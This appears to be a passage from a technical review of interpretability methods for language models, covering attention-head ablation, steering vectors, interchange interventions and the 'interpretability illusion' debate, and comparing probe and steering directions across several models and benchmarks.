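| Component | Share in the gap | Fall in the gap after removal |
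|---|---|---|
| Early head whose output later heads erase | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Head with an effective backup | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Head that only affects where later heads attend | 0 | 1.0 |

The first two rows look alike, so telling erasure from backup takes a further experiment, such as measuring how the later heads' shares change.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a common mistake in removal experiments. If an experimenter sets some entries of the attention layer's output to zero after the output matrix has combined the heads, they delete part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The measure of success must also be able to get worse. GPT-2 small gets 0% of arithmetic problems right, so no removal can lower its accuracy, and finding no effect there is uninformative. The paper also calls for comparisons with matched heads on data that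 wasn't used to choose the heads.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed component. Zero may lie far outside the component's normal range, so Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding it or keeping the normalisation scale fixed during the removal. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by their dot products with the difference of two token vectors, then tests the leading ones by zeroing and patching. It does not assume that the heads' shares add up to the effect. According to the paper, successful patching does not prove that the chosen heads could produce the effect alone, because the rest of the model is still running.

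Recent tests of this kind give attribution qualified support. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) deals with questions about a fact that is hidden in a long text and worded differently from the question. It ranks heads higher when their contribution to the right answer's score comes from the passage containing the fact. Replacing the top-ranked heads' outputs with their averages sharply reduced the quality of the answers on 800 new trials. Because deleting anything that raises the answer's score must lower it, the researchers also removed heads with equally large contributions that came mostly from elsewhere in the text. This did no more harm than removing random heads. The size and source of a head's contribution together predicted the effect of removing it, while size alone did not.

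In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), removing the six heads with the largest projections onto the output lowered a classifier's F1 score by only 0.009 to 0.015. With effects this small, self-repair and redundancy are hard to distinguish from a poor choice of heads.

A more ambitious response includes indirect effects in the dot product. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) start with the output token's vector and carry it backwards through the network, holding the activations from the original run constant. At each layer, they add the directions that later components would turn into a higher score for the token. They then score each component by the dot product of its output with this adjusted vector, so a head that only affects later heads can receive credit.

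Across all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the name task, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the results of exact patching, and the two top-20 lists shared 14 heads. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but 0.39 over all heads, which the researchers attributed to the roughly 900 heads whose effects are too small to rank reliably. On long texts, the method took 129 seconds and patching took 5,371, so the method is a practical way to choose which components to patch.

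## Changing the activation along a direction

Removing a component removes its entire output, which usually carries information about many properties. Editing an activation along one direction is narrower, because it changes only the projection onto that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Adding to the projection, removing it, and replacing it with its value from another input each test a different claim about how the network uses it.

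### What each edit tests

Adding a multiple of a direction tests whether a higher reading is *sufficient* to produce a behaviour, and projecting the direction out tests whether the reading is *necessary* for it. A reading can pass one test and fail the other. Imagine two networks whose output depends on two readings, p and q, each either 0 or 1. The first outputs the larger reading, so setting p to 1 is sufficient for an output of 1 but not necessary, because q could be 1 instead. The second outputs the smaller, so p must be 1 for the output to be 1, but that isn't sufficient because q must be 1 too.

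| Edit | Output is the larger reading | Output is the smaller reading |
|---|---|---|
| Start at p = q = 0 and add 1 to p | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 0 |
| Start at p = q = 1 and project out p | stays at 1 | falls from 1 to 0 |

Both networks use p. Projecting out p doesn't reveal this in the first network, where q acts as a backup, and adding p doesn't reveal it in the second, where p does nothing without q. If one test shows no effect, the other is still worth running.

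Interchange uses a reading from a real input, so it tests whether differences of the size that occur between real inputs affect the output. Copying the reading from an input with the property into one without it resembles a test of sufficiency, and the reverse resembles a test of necessity.

A direction is sufficient for a behavior only given the rest of the activation and the network that processes it. If projecting out the direction leaves the behavior unchanged, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property, because removing one direction may not erase the property from the activation.

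### Strength, layer and tokens

A result at a single steering strength is hard to interpret, so researchers plot the effect against the strength, α. For small α the change in a score is roughly α times its sensitivity to the direction, which gives a straight line through zero. At high α, normalisation bends the curve. Suppose the activation has length L and the direction u is perpendicular to it. Adding αu increases the length to √(L² + α²), and the next normalisation step divides by this larger length. Leaving aside the learned constants, the effect on the readings is:

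| Strength α | Normalised reading along u, as a share of its maximum | What is left of readings perpendicular to u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1L | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 0.5L | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| L | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2L | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4L | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Increasing the steering strength from 2L to 4L raises the target reading by less than a tenth and nearly halves all the others, including those the network uses for grammar and staying on topic. This is probably one reason strong steering produces repetitive or incoherent text. A dose curve should therefore show fluency alongside the target behaviour.

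The curve also needs a point at zero, where no vector is added. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers planted concepts such as "bread" in Google's Gemma 3 27B by adding a vector to its activations, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Before the training that turned it into a chatbot, the model answered yes in about 40% of trials with a planted concept and 42.3% of trials without one, so its yes answers were not evidence of detection. The chatbot version gave no false alarms in the main set-up, so its yes answers are informative.

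The choice of layer can change what the experiment measures. Detection peaked when the researchers added the concept vector in the middle layers, while the model's ability to name the concept kept improving towards the late layers. Naming is the less interesting result, since adding a "bread" vector near the output makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects the concept. The researchers used layer 37 of 62 and a strength of 4, which gave the most trials where the model both detected the concept and named it correctly.

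An experimenter must also choose which tokens to edit. Editing every token, including those the model is generating, directly affects each word of the answer. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept only in the first turn of a two-turn prompt, so a later report of it had to rely on what the network had stored. Editing too few tokens can hide an effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) describe two versions of a film review that differ in an adjective and a verb. In an early layer of a small Qwen model, replacing the activation at either word alone shifted the model's verdict about half as far as replacing the whole layer.

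### What a random direction controls for

Comparing the chosen direction with random directions of the same length tests whether any change of that size would have had the same effect. This test is easy to pass because activations vary mostly within a small part of the space, and a random direction lies almost entirely outside that part, where the network may respond weakly. A harder test compares the chosen direction with a mean difference computed from shuffled labels or for an unrelated property, rescaled to the same length.

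Random directions are an even weaker control for interchange, because the size of the edit depends on how much the two inputs differ along the direction. If two activations in 4,096 dimensions are 10 apart, their readings along a random direction typically differ by 10/64, or about 0.16. The interchange moves the activation by only that much, so it would almost always have no effect. A fair comparison requires another direction along which the inputs differ about as much as they do along the direction being tested.

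### Swapping one reading of a planted concept

Gemma reported some planted concepts nearly every time, such as "garlic" (100%), and others never, such as "silk" (0%). To test whether one direction explained this, the researchers divided 500 concepts into 242 that the model detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They computed the difference between the two groups' mean concept vectors and split each concept vector into a part along this direction and a remainder. They then replaced one of the two parts with the corresponding part from a random concept in the other group and measured how often the model detected the resulting vector.

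| Group | Unchanged | Reading replaced | Remainder replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Replacing this reading closed slightly less than half of the gap between the two groups, and replacing the remainder closed around 40%. If detection depended only on the reading, replacing it would have made the groups swap detection rates, and replacing the remainder would have changed nothing. If the direction were irrelevant, only replacing the remainder would have had an effect. One direction therefore carries about as much of the signal as the other 5,375 dimensions together, but far from all of it. The design also favored the single direction, because the researchers chose the 32% cut-off that made the two groups easiest to separate linearly.

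They repeated the experiment with a direction fitted by ridge regression to predict each concept's detection rate. Replacing the reading along this direction lowered detection in the first group from 65.3% to 49.6%, while replacing the rest of the activation lowered it to 31.6%. Intervening along a direction fitted for prediction had less effect than intervening along a mean difference, as it did in the image networks of Pahde and colleagues.

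A test with opposite vectors gives another reason to doubt that a single reading determines whether the model detects a planted vector. The researchers took pairs of concepts, A and B, and planted A − B in some trials and B − A in others. These two vectors have opposite readings along every direction. If the model said yes only when one particular reading was high enough, and said no when nothing was planted, it could detect at most one of them. In 23.3% of pairs from the often-detected group, the model detected both.

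These swaps exchange parts of vectors that the researchers added, so they show how the network responds to inserted concepts but not that it uses the direction when processing ordinary text.

The same study shows why it helps to test both necessity and sufficiency. It used a transcoder to split the MLPs' outputs into features, and selected the 200 whose direct shares most favoured the answer "No". Planting a concept suppresses many of these features. When the researchers reset them, a few at a time, to their values in a run with nothing planted, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, so their suppression was largely necessary. Copying the suppressed values into a run with nothing planted made the model report a concept in at most 25.1% of trials, so the suppression was only partly sufficient. The 200 features whose shares most favoured "Yes" had almost no effect in either test, although direct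 logit attribution would have ranked them as the top causes.

### Predicting whether steering will work

Steering succeeds for some properties and fails for others, and trying every layer and strength takes a lot of compute. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a check that requires no steering. It uses the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation to an intermediate layer's activation and computes the result's dot product with every output token's vector, as if the network ended at that layer. The paper measures how well the property is already aligned with the output at that layer by accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct token gets the highest score.

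To test the check, Billa took the mean difference between prompts with a chosen answer and the rest, added it to the other prompts, and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose. For a task about continents, the logit lens reached a peak accuracy of 0.70, and steering raised the probability by 0.77 in Llama-8B. For tasks about whether numbers are odd or even, peak accuracy stayed below 0.05 and the probability typically rose by less than 0.01. Across 24 tasks with matched formats, peak accuracy and the largest steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in each of five models. Tasks with near-zero accuracy don't fully explain this correlation, since it was still 0.86 in Qwen-7B and 0.84 in Llama-8B among tasks with accuracy above 0.1.

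The check can also help choose a layer. On five broader tasks in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens scored zero up to layer 15 and improved sharply between layers 18 and 24. So steering at the middle layer, a common default, did little. To account for side effects, Billa divided the gain in probability by how much steering shifted the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at the recommended layer and 0.094 at the middle one.

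Part of this success is close to guaranteed, because if few components follow the edited layer, adding a vector changes each token's score by roughly the vector's dot product with that token's own vector. A measure based on those dot products should therefore predict how steering changes the next token. The measure and the effect of steering also both tend to rise with depth. After Billa controlled for the layer, the correlation across layers in Gemma fell from 0.78 to 0.51 but was still clear. The result is useful for quickly checking whether a single-word answer is steerable, but it is weaker evidence of how the network represents the property.

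It also has a narrow range. When Billa compared tasks that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation between peak accuracy and steering success was 0.18, indistinguishable from zero. All the tasks in these comparisons have one-token answers, whereas most practical steering aims at a style or disposition that shows only over many words. For some broad behaviours, such as refusing requests, steering can work well at the middle layer.

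### Why the same push works on some inputs and fails on others

These figures are averages over prompts. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering results also vary from one input to another. Gao and colleagues report this finding and offer their cylindrical representation hypothesis to explain it.

For a given input, let r be the current state and r_c a state that would produce fluent text expressing the target concept. The difference r_c − r is the ideal change to the state for that input, and in the hypothesis, the *axis* is the direction of this difference. Moving from r to r_c usually changes several concepts at once, and their directions may overlap. Suppose the target concept contributes (2, 1) and another concept contributes (1, −1). The difference is then (3, 0), so the axis is horizontal because the two vertical contributions cancel.

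A steering vector averaged over many inputs rarely lies exactly on this axis. The vectors (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) are both 9.5 degrees off it, but the first leans towards the target concept's contribution and the second towards the competing one. Under the hypothesis, the first would activate the concept more readily. In more dimensions, the deviation can point anywhere around the axis. Gao and colleagues summarise the deviation in a plane perpendicular to the axis and divide that plane into sectors where it helps or hinders activation. The resulting cylinder gives the hypothesis its name.

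They argue that we can infer the size of the deviation but not whether it helps, because different contributions can produce the same difference. In the example, the difference (3, 0) could also have come from a target contribution of (2, −1) and a competing one of (1, 1), in which case the downward deviation would be the helpful one.

The paper reports patterns that fit this account across 100 concepts and several models. But the theory assumes an idealised space in which every point corresponds to one output, whereas real steering changes an intermediate layer, and non-linear processing follows. The rule for which sectors help is also an assumption about how competing concepts affect the output, not a consequence of the geometry. Much of the same variation has a simpler explanation. The output's sensitivity to a direction depends on the rest of the activation, so the same push can have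 different effects on different inputs. Lampinen and colleagues' direction, whose effect reversed after a long conversation, is an extreme case.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Even when steering works reliably, it may not single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument with the network's Jacobian J, the table of how fast each output score changes with each entry of the activation. For a small push αv, the scores change by αJv. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

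J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect, however long n is. Behaviour alone could not tell us which of them represents the concept.

The algebra is correct for one prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt, and n must satisfy Jn = 0 on every prompt to be undetectable in general. For example, if an activation has two entries and the output responds only to the first on one prompt and only to the second on another, each prompt has an undetectable direction, but no direction is undetectable on both. The proof does not establish that a shared undetectable direction exists, and it holds only for pushes small enough that the response is linear.

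Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two chatbots towards traits such as formality and politeness, and scored the replies with text classifiers. Adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector changed the scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average for every trait. But the paper describes these random vectors as having length one, and vectors that short would make little difference next to a much longer steering vector, whatever their direction.

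A second test, which compared next-token scores directly, used random vectors as long as the steering vector, and its results are less favourable. Adding the random vector moved the scores 85% to 105% as much as steering had in Qwen2.5-3B, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper emphasises a different ratio, which is this movement divided by the distance between the scores under steering and the scores under an unrelated vector of the same length. A network that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. The ratio in Qwen was close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73, although the paper presents it as a sign that perpendicular vectors disturb the model less.

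Llama's ratios of 0.47 to 0.68 suggest that it responds less to random directions than to the steering vector, but the experiments do not show that most directions have no effect. Overall, they support the claim that quite different vectors can produce text that a trait classifier scores similarly, so such scores cannot identify a concept's direction.

### Waking an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that interchange can change the output through a route the network does not normally use, even though interchange uses only readings that the network itself produced.

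If a network's activation for an input x is (x, 0) and its output is twice the second entry, the output is always 0. The first entry varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so its direction is *disconnected*. Changing the second entry would change the output, but that entry is 0 for every input, so its direction is *dormant*.

An interchange along u = (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between the two axes, can take the reading from x = 5 and insert it into a run on x = 1. The two readings differ by 4/√2, and adding that multiple of u changes the activation from (1, 0) to (3, 2). The output rises from 0 to 4. The inputs differ only in the disconnected first entry, but the interchange adds half of that difference to the dormant second entry, which affects the output. Replacing the whole activation with the one from x = 5 gives (5, 0) and leaves the output at 0.

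The example in the paper has a third entry, which carries the input to the output. The activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second entry plus the third, so it equals x. Interchanging along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. Interchanging the third entry also gives 5, so the output alone doesn't show which direction is better.

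Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small with the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for which of the two names comes first. One search covered the 3,072 numbers inside an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The MLP's output matrix maps these to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output, and many directions are disconnected. The other search covered the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows the percentage of the gap between the two names' scores that each interchange removed.

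| What the interchange replaced | Fall in the gap | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's internal activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Changing the MLP activation along a single direction had a large effect, although replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers kept only the part of the direction that the output matrix reads. In the residual stream, replacing the whole activation had a strong effect too. The researchers also computed a direction there without a search, using the gradient of the name-moving heads' attention to each name. Interchanging activations along it removed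 111.5% of the gap. They concluded that the direction in the MLP was an "interpretability illusion" and the one in the residual stream was faithful.

### The reply, and what survives it

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, first object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good directions. In the three-entry network, the third entry's direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. Interchanging along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect is left, so the test would count a direction that everyone regards as faithful as an illusion.

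That calculation puts a vector of length 0.45 into a formula meant for vectors of length one. After rescaling, the interchange gives 5 again, so the faithful direction passes the test, but so does the misleading one. The toy network outputs a single number, so the readable part of any direction lies along (0, 2, 1), and interchanging along that always produces the full effect. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions in this example, though their arithmetic is not the best reason.

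Makelov and colleagues concede another weakness of the toy network in a footnote. Rotating its axes can make the misleading direction take the role of the faithful one, so the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes. They reply that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the contents of different components. Replacing the third entry with its value from another input also produces (1, 0, 5), a state that never occurs because the first and third entries are always equal. Only an interchange along (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction in which the activation varies, produces a natural state, (5, 0, 5).

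The MLP direction in GPT-2 has a real effect, although it flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. GPT-2's average logit gap is about 3.5, which means odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7% of that gap lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. The percentage would be misleading if the gap were tiny, since an edit that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the gap but changes almost nothing. With a gap as large as GPT-2's, several components with similar effects could flip the answer together.

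Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument about a second experiment, on factual recall. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A search with thousands of adjustable numbers can easily find some direction that turns one given answer into another. The direction would be evidence of how the model stores facts only if it also worked on facts that were not used in the search.

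The two sides also disagree about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues consider a pathway that an intervention can activate to be a fact about the network, which interpretability methods ought to find. Makelov and colleagues could agree and still object to inferring that the network uses the pathway without intervention. Their evidence does not depend on the toy network or its labels. Replacing the MLP activation along one direction had a large effect on the output, but replacing the whole activation did not shift the output the same way.

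Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general rule. Let Δ be the difference between the two inputs' activations, and w the gradient of the output score. To a first approximation, interchanging along a unit vector d changes the score by

effect(d) = (d·w)(d·Δ)

and the effects along any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, which is the effect of replacing the whole activation. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. In the two-entry network, w = (0, 2) and Δ = (4, 0), so the effect is 4 along (1, 1)/√2 and −4 along (1, −1)/√2, and the sum is zero. In GPT-2's MLP, the dimensions outside the learned direction would have to contribute about −55%.

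The formula also explains why a search finds such directions. The largest effect any single direction can have is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

which is 4 in the example, so the misleading direction is the best one available. In general, the maximum lies halfway between the direction in which the activation changes and the direction that the output reads. A search rewarded for a larger effect will move towards that mixture whenever the two differ. Interchanging along either of the two directions by itself, when w·Δ is not zero, gives exactly the effect of the whole.

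In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, changing the activation along a direction trained with the usual objective moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained directions in fourteen models to match the effect of replacing the whole input, keeping everything else the same. Most of the excess effect disappeared, which suggests that the training objective caused it. By this standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful has some excess effect, since it removed 140.7% of the gap, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

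An excess of that size doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. A direction can also be wrong when its effect is smaller than that of replacing the whole activation, because a mixture of disconnected and dormant parts can have a modest effect. The comparison is still useful because replacing the whole activation involves no training, so no training objective could inflate the result.

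## One direction used both to detect and to steer

Researchers often train a detector and then steer along its direction, or find a direction for steering and then use it as a monitor. Chen and colleagues designed *persona vectors* for both uses. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a personality trait. It automatically collects activations with and without the trait and takes the mean difference as the persona vector. Projecting activations onto this vector monitors the trait, and adding a negative multiple of the vector suppresses it, for example after fine-tuning has accidentally changed a model's character. Other researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions, and showed that they can be combined algebraically.

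Screening training data uses the same projection as monitoring. If the answers in a training set project further along the vector than the model's own answers would, training on them should push the model towards the trait, so a developer could remove the worst examples beforehand. Both uses depend on the projection tracking the trait, whereas suppression requires that a push along the vector changes behaviour.

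### Between the best probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested both conditions on a whole family of directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. With δ as the mean difference, the family is

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ, rescaled to length one

where Σ_W describes how activations vary within each of the two groups, averaged over the groups. As with the ridge probes described earlier, a small λ gives a filter and a very large λ gives the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average within-group variance per dimension.

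Suppose δ = (2, 1) and the within-group variances are 7 and 1, so τ = 4. With λ = 0, the direction is proportional to (2/7, 1) and is 47 degrees from δ. With λ = τ, it is proportional to (2/11, 1/5) and is 21 degrees from δ. With λ = 10τ, it is 3 degrees from δ.

Comparing steering directions fairly is harder than comparing probes, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. If every push had the same length, the winner might simply be the direction that disturbs the model most. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at an equal *side effect*, which they measured on 200 neutral sentences:

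K = average over sentences x of Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p′(y|x)]

Here p(y|x) is the probability of y as the next token after sentence x, and p′(y|x) is the same probability with the push. K is zero if the push changes none of these predictions. For each model and property, the researchers set K to the value produced by a push along the mean difference with a tenth of the activation's length, or a hundredth in Gemma, whose activations are about 40,000 long. The resulting values were between 0.0013 and 0.0028, roughly the effect of shifting a 50:50 choice between two words to 53:47.

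The truthfulness test used TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions with true and false answers. The steering effect was the increase in the log probability of the true answer relative to the best-scoring false one. The sentiment test used 2,000 Yelp reviews. Each prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the steering effect was the shift in the log odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

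In all six combinations of model and property, the best probe had a λ near τ and an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions were much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. "Matched" refers to a second run in which the probe and the steering test used the same texts. For the last two columns, the researchers chose the best steering direction on one part of the held-out data and tested it on another.

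| Property and model | Best AUROC | Effect at λ = τ | Same, matched | Chosen best direction | Same, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
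| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The best truthfulness probe steered 21–64% as well as the mean difference. The best sentiment probe (λ = 3τ in Llama and Qwen, λ = τ in Gemma) steered 99–111% as well, so a single direction could both detect sentiment and steer it, although an intermediate direction steered even better.

In Gemma, the mean-difference direction detected truthfulness and sentiment poorly, with AUROCs of 0.596 and 0.631, but shifting activations along it still changed the model's behaviour. Most of the direction's length seems to come from components unrelated to the property. These components add enough variation to the projection to obscure the property, but they don't cancel the effect of the relevant component when steering.

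A simple approximation explains much of the pattern. If only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the behaviour, then

effect of w / effect of δ ≈ (strength of w / strength of δ) × cos(w, δ)

where both strengths are those that produce the permitted side effect. Near the probe end of the family the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the directions could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the mean difference. They therefore steered weakly, as we would expect of filters. Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The approximation was too low for sentiment in Qwen, where it predicted 1.19 at λ = 100τ and the measured value was 1.51. Something perpendicular to the mean difference must also have affected sentiment there.

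The matched run weakens the favourable result for sentiment. In the main run, the probe used up to 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the steering prompt, the direction at λ = τ was 22–54% as effective at steering as the mean difference, and the intermediate directions kept their advantage only in Qwen. The best probe also moved towards the mean difference. In Llama, it was now at λ = 32τ and steering was best from 100τ to 316τ, so the two optima were closer than the drop from 0.76 to 0.22 suggests.

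Gemma's matched figures for truthfulness are weaker evidence for using one direction both to detect and to steer than they appear, because the comparison is with a much weakened mean difference. Removing an instruction from the steering prompt had cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19.

In all six matched comparisons, the best directions for steering were still nearer the mean difference than the best directions for detection. Sadeghi and Becker also tested ten layers in each model and found the same order in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, although in four of the 59 the ranges of near-best directions for steering and detection overlapped. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference did not steer towards truth at all.

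This is good evidence, but only about two properties in three models. The truthfulness directions came from TruthfulQA and were tested on other questions from the same collection, so they may not carry over to other kinds of truth. The directions in the family were all calculated by formula, and a trained logistic probe might behave differently. A larger margin for the true answer doesn't necessarily change which answer the model gives.

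### Carrying a direction to another model

Reading and pushing also follow different rules when a researcher carries a direction from one model to another. Suppose that we can approximate model B's activation on any text from model A's, and the reverse:

a_B ≈ Ma_A + b and a_A ≈ Na_B + c

If we push A's activation by v, the estimated activation in B moves by Mv, because b cancels. A steering direction therefore travels through M. For a probe with weights w, substituting the second formula into w·a_A gives

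w·a_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·a_B + w·c

so the corresponding probe in B is Nᵀw. The two rules agree if M and Nᵀ are the same, as they are for a rotation, but not in general.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted these maps on neutral text. Probes carried between the three models kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance performance, and mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect. When the target was Gemma, probes carried with the wrong rule kept at most 17% of the above-chance performance.

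Probes kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons, but this advantage is partly an effect of the scale. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe with an AUROC near 1 can lose much of the separation between the groups while its AUROC drops only a little. When the separation was measured directly, probes kept the larger share in nine of the 12 comparisons. The comparisons are also far from independent because they reuse the same three models. The maps were less accurate on the texts about truth and sentiment than on neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from a disagreement between the models.

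### The best layer for each job

Many researchers steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice in three models that accept text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise five emotions at every layer. For steering, they took the mean difference between emotional and neutral examples, removed the two directions along which the data varied most, and added the result, scaled to 12% of the activation's length. A separate classifier then labelled the emotion of the generated text.

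In two of the models, reading peaked 7 and 10 layers after steering. In the third, MiniCPM-o-4.5, it peaked 9 layers before. Sadeghi and Becker's layer comparison allows the same calculation for truthfulness and sentiment:

| Model and property | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, emotions | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, emotions | 32 | 25 | 15 |
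| MiniCPM-o-4.5, emotions | 36 | 10 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 32 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, truthfulness | 32 | 16 | 14 |
| Gemma-3-12B, truthfulness | 48 | 24 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentiment | 32 | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, sentiment | 32 | 18 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-12B, sentiment | 48 | 21 | 24 |

Reading peaked later than steering in five of the nine rows and earlier in four, so there is no general order. The choice of behaviour probably matters. The sentiment test measured the probability of single words such as "great", which a late push can change almost directly. Choosing between a true and a false answer takes more processing, so a push has to arrive before that processing is over. (The side effect that Sadeghi and Becker allowed differed between layers, so small differences in their steering columns mean little.)

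Comparing only the best layers for detection and steering can also exaggerate the gap between them. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe had reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering, so using layer 20 for both would have sacrificed little detection accuracy. But at the probe's best layer, 27, which is the model's last, adding the joy direction raised the classifier's average probability of joy by only 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. Llama's truthfulness results are similar. At layer 28 of 32, the best probe still had an AUROC of 0.937, but steering with the mean difference had only 2% of the effect it had at layer 10.

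Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap between good and bad layers, but they compare steering at four layers together, which raised the probability of joy by 0.55, with steering at layer 27 alone. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. That ratio is very uncertain, because each condition used only 30 prompts and the confidence interval at layer 27 includes zero.

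They also propose that steering works best in a band from about half to three-quarters of the way through any network. Three peaks are little evidence for such a rule, and MiniCPM's peak is doubtful. When they steered MiniCPM at four layers, the effect on joy was 0.022 with an interval that included zero, so they hardly showed that the model could be steered. Llama's best layer for steering truthfulness is also well before this band.

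Their explanation is that a push works after the model has represented the emotion but before it has selected a word. They turned this into a formula that multiplies how far the probe's accuracy exceeds one threshold by the number of layers remaining beyond another. With both thresholds fitted separately to each model, the formula gave the right layer for Qwen but was off by one layer for Phi-4 and by nine for MiniCPM. Fitting two thresholds can easily produce one correct layer, so the Qwen result is weak support for the explanation.

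### Five hundred concepts

Truthfulness and sentiment may be unusual properties. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote passages that expressed it, and most of the methods could learn from 144 labelled examples.

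The detection task was to separate such passages from others. Some of the others used a related word in a different sense, as a passage about savings banks would for a concept about river banks. In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers steered it towards the concept. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept's presence, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

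3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores nothing, while ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and calculated the final score on the other half. These are the averages over both models and layers:

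| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
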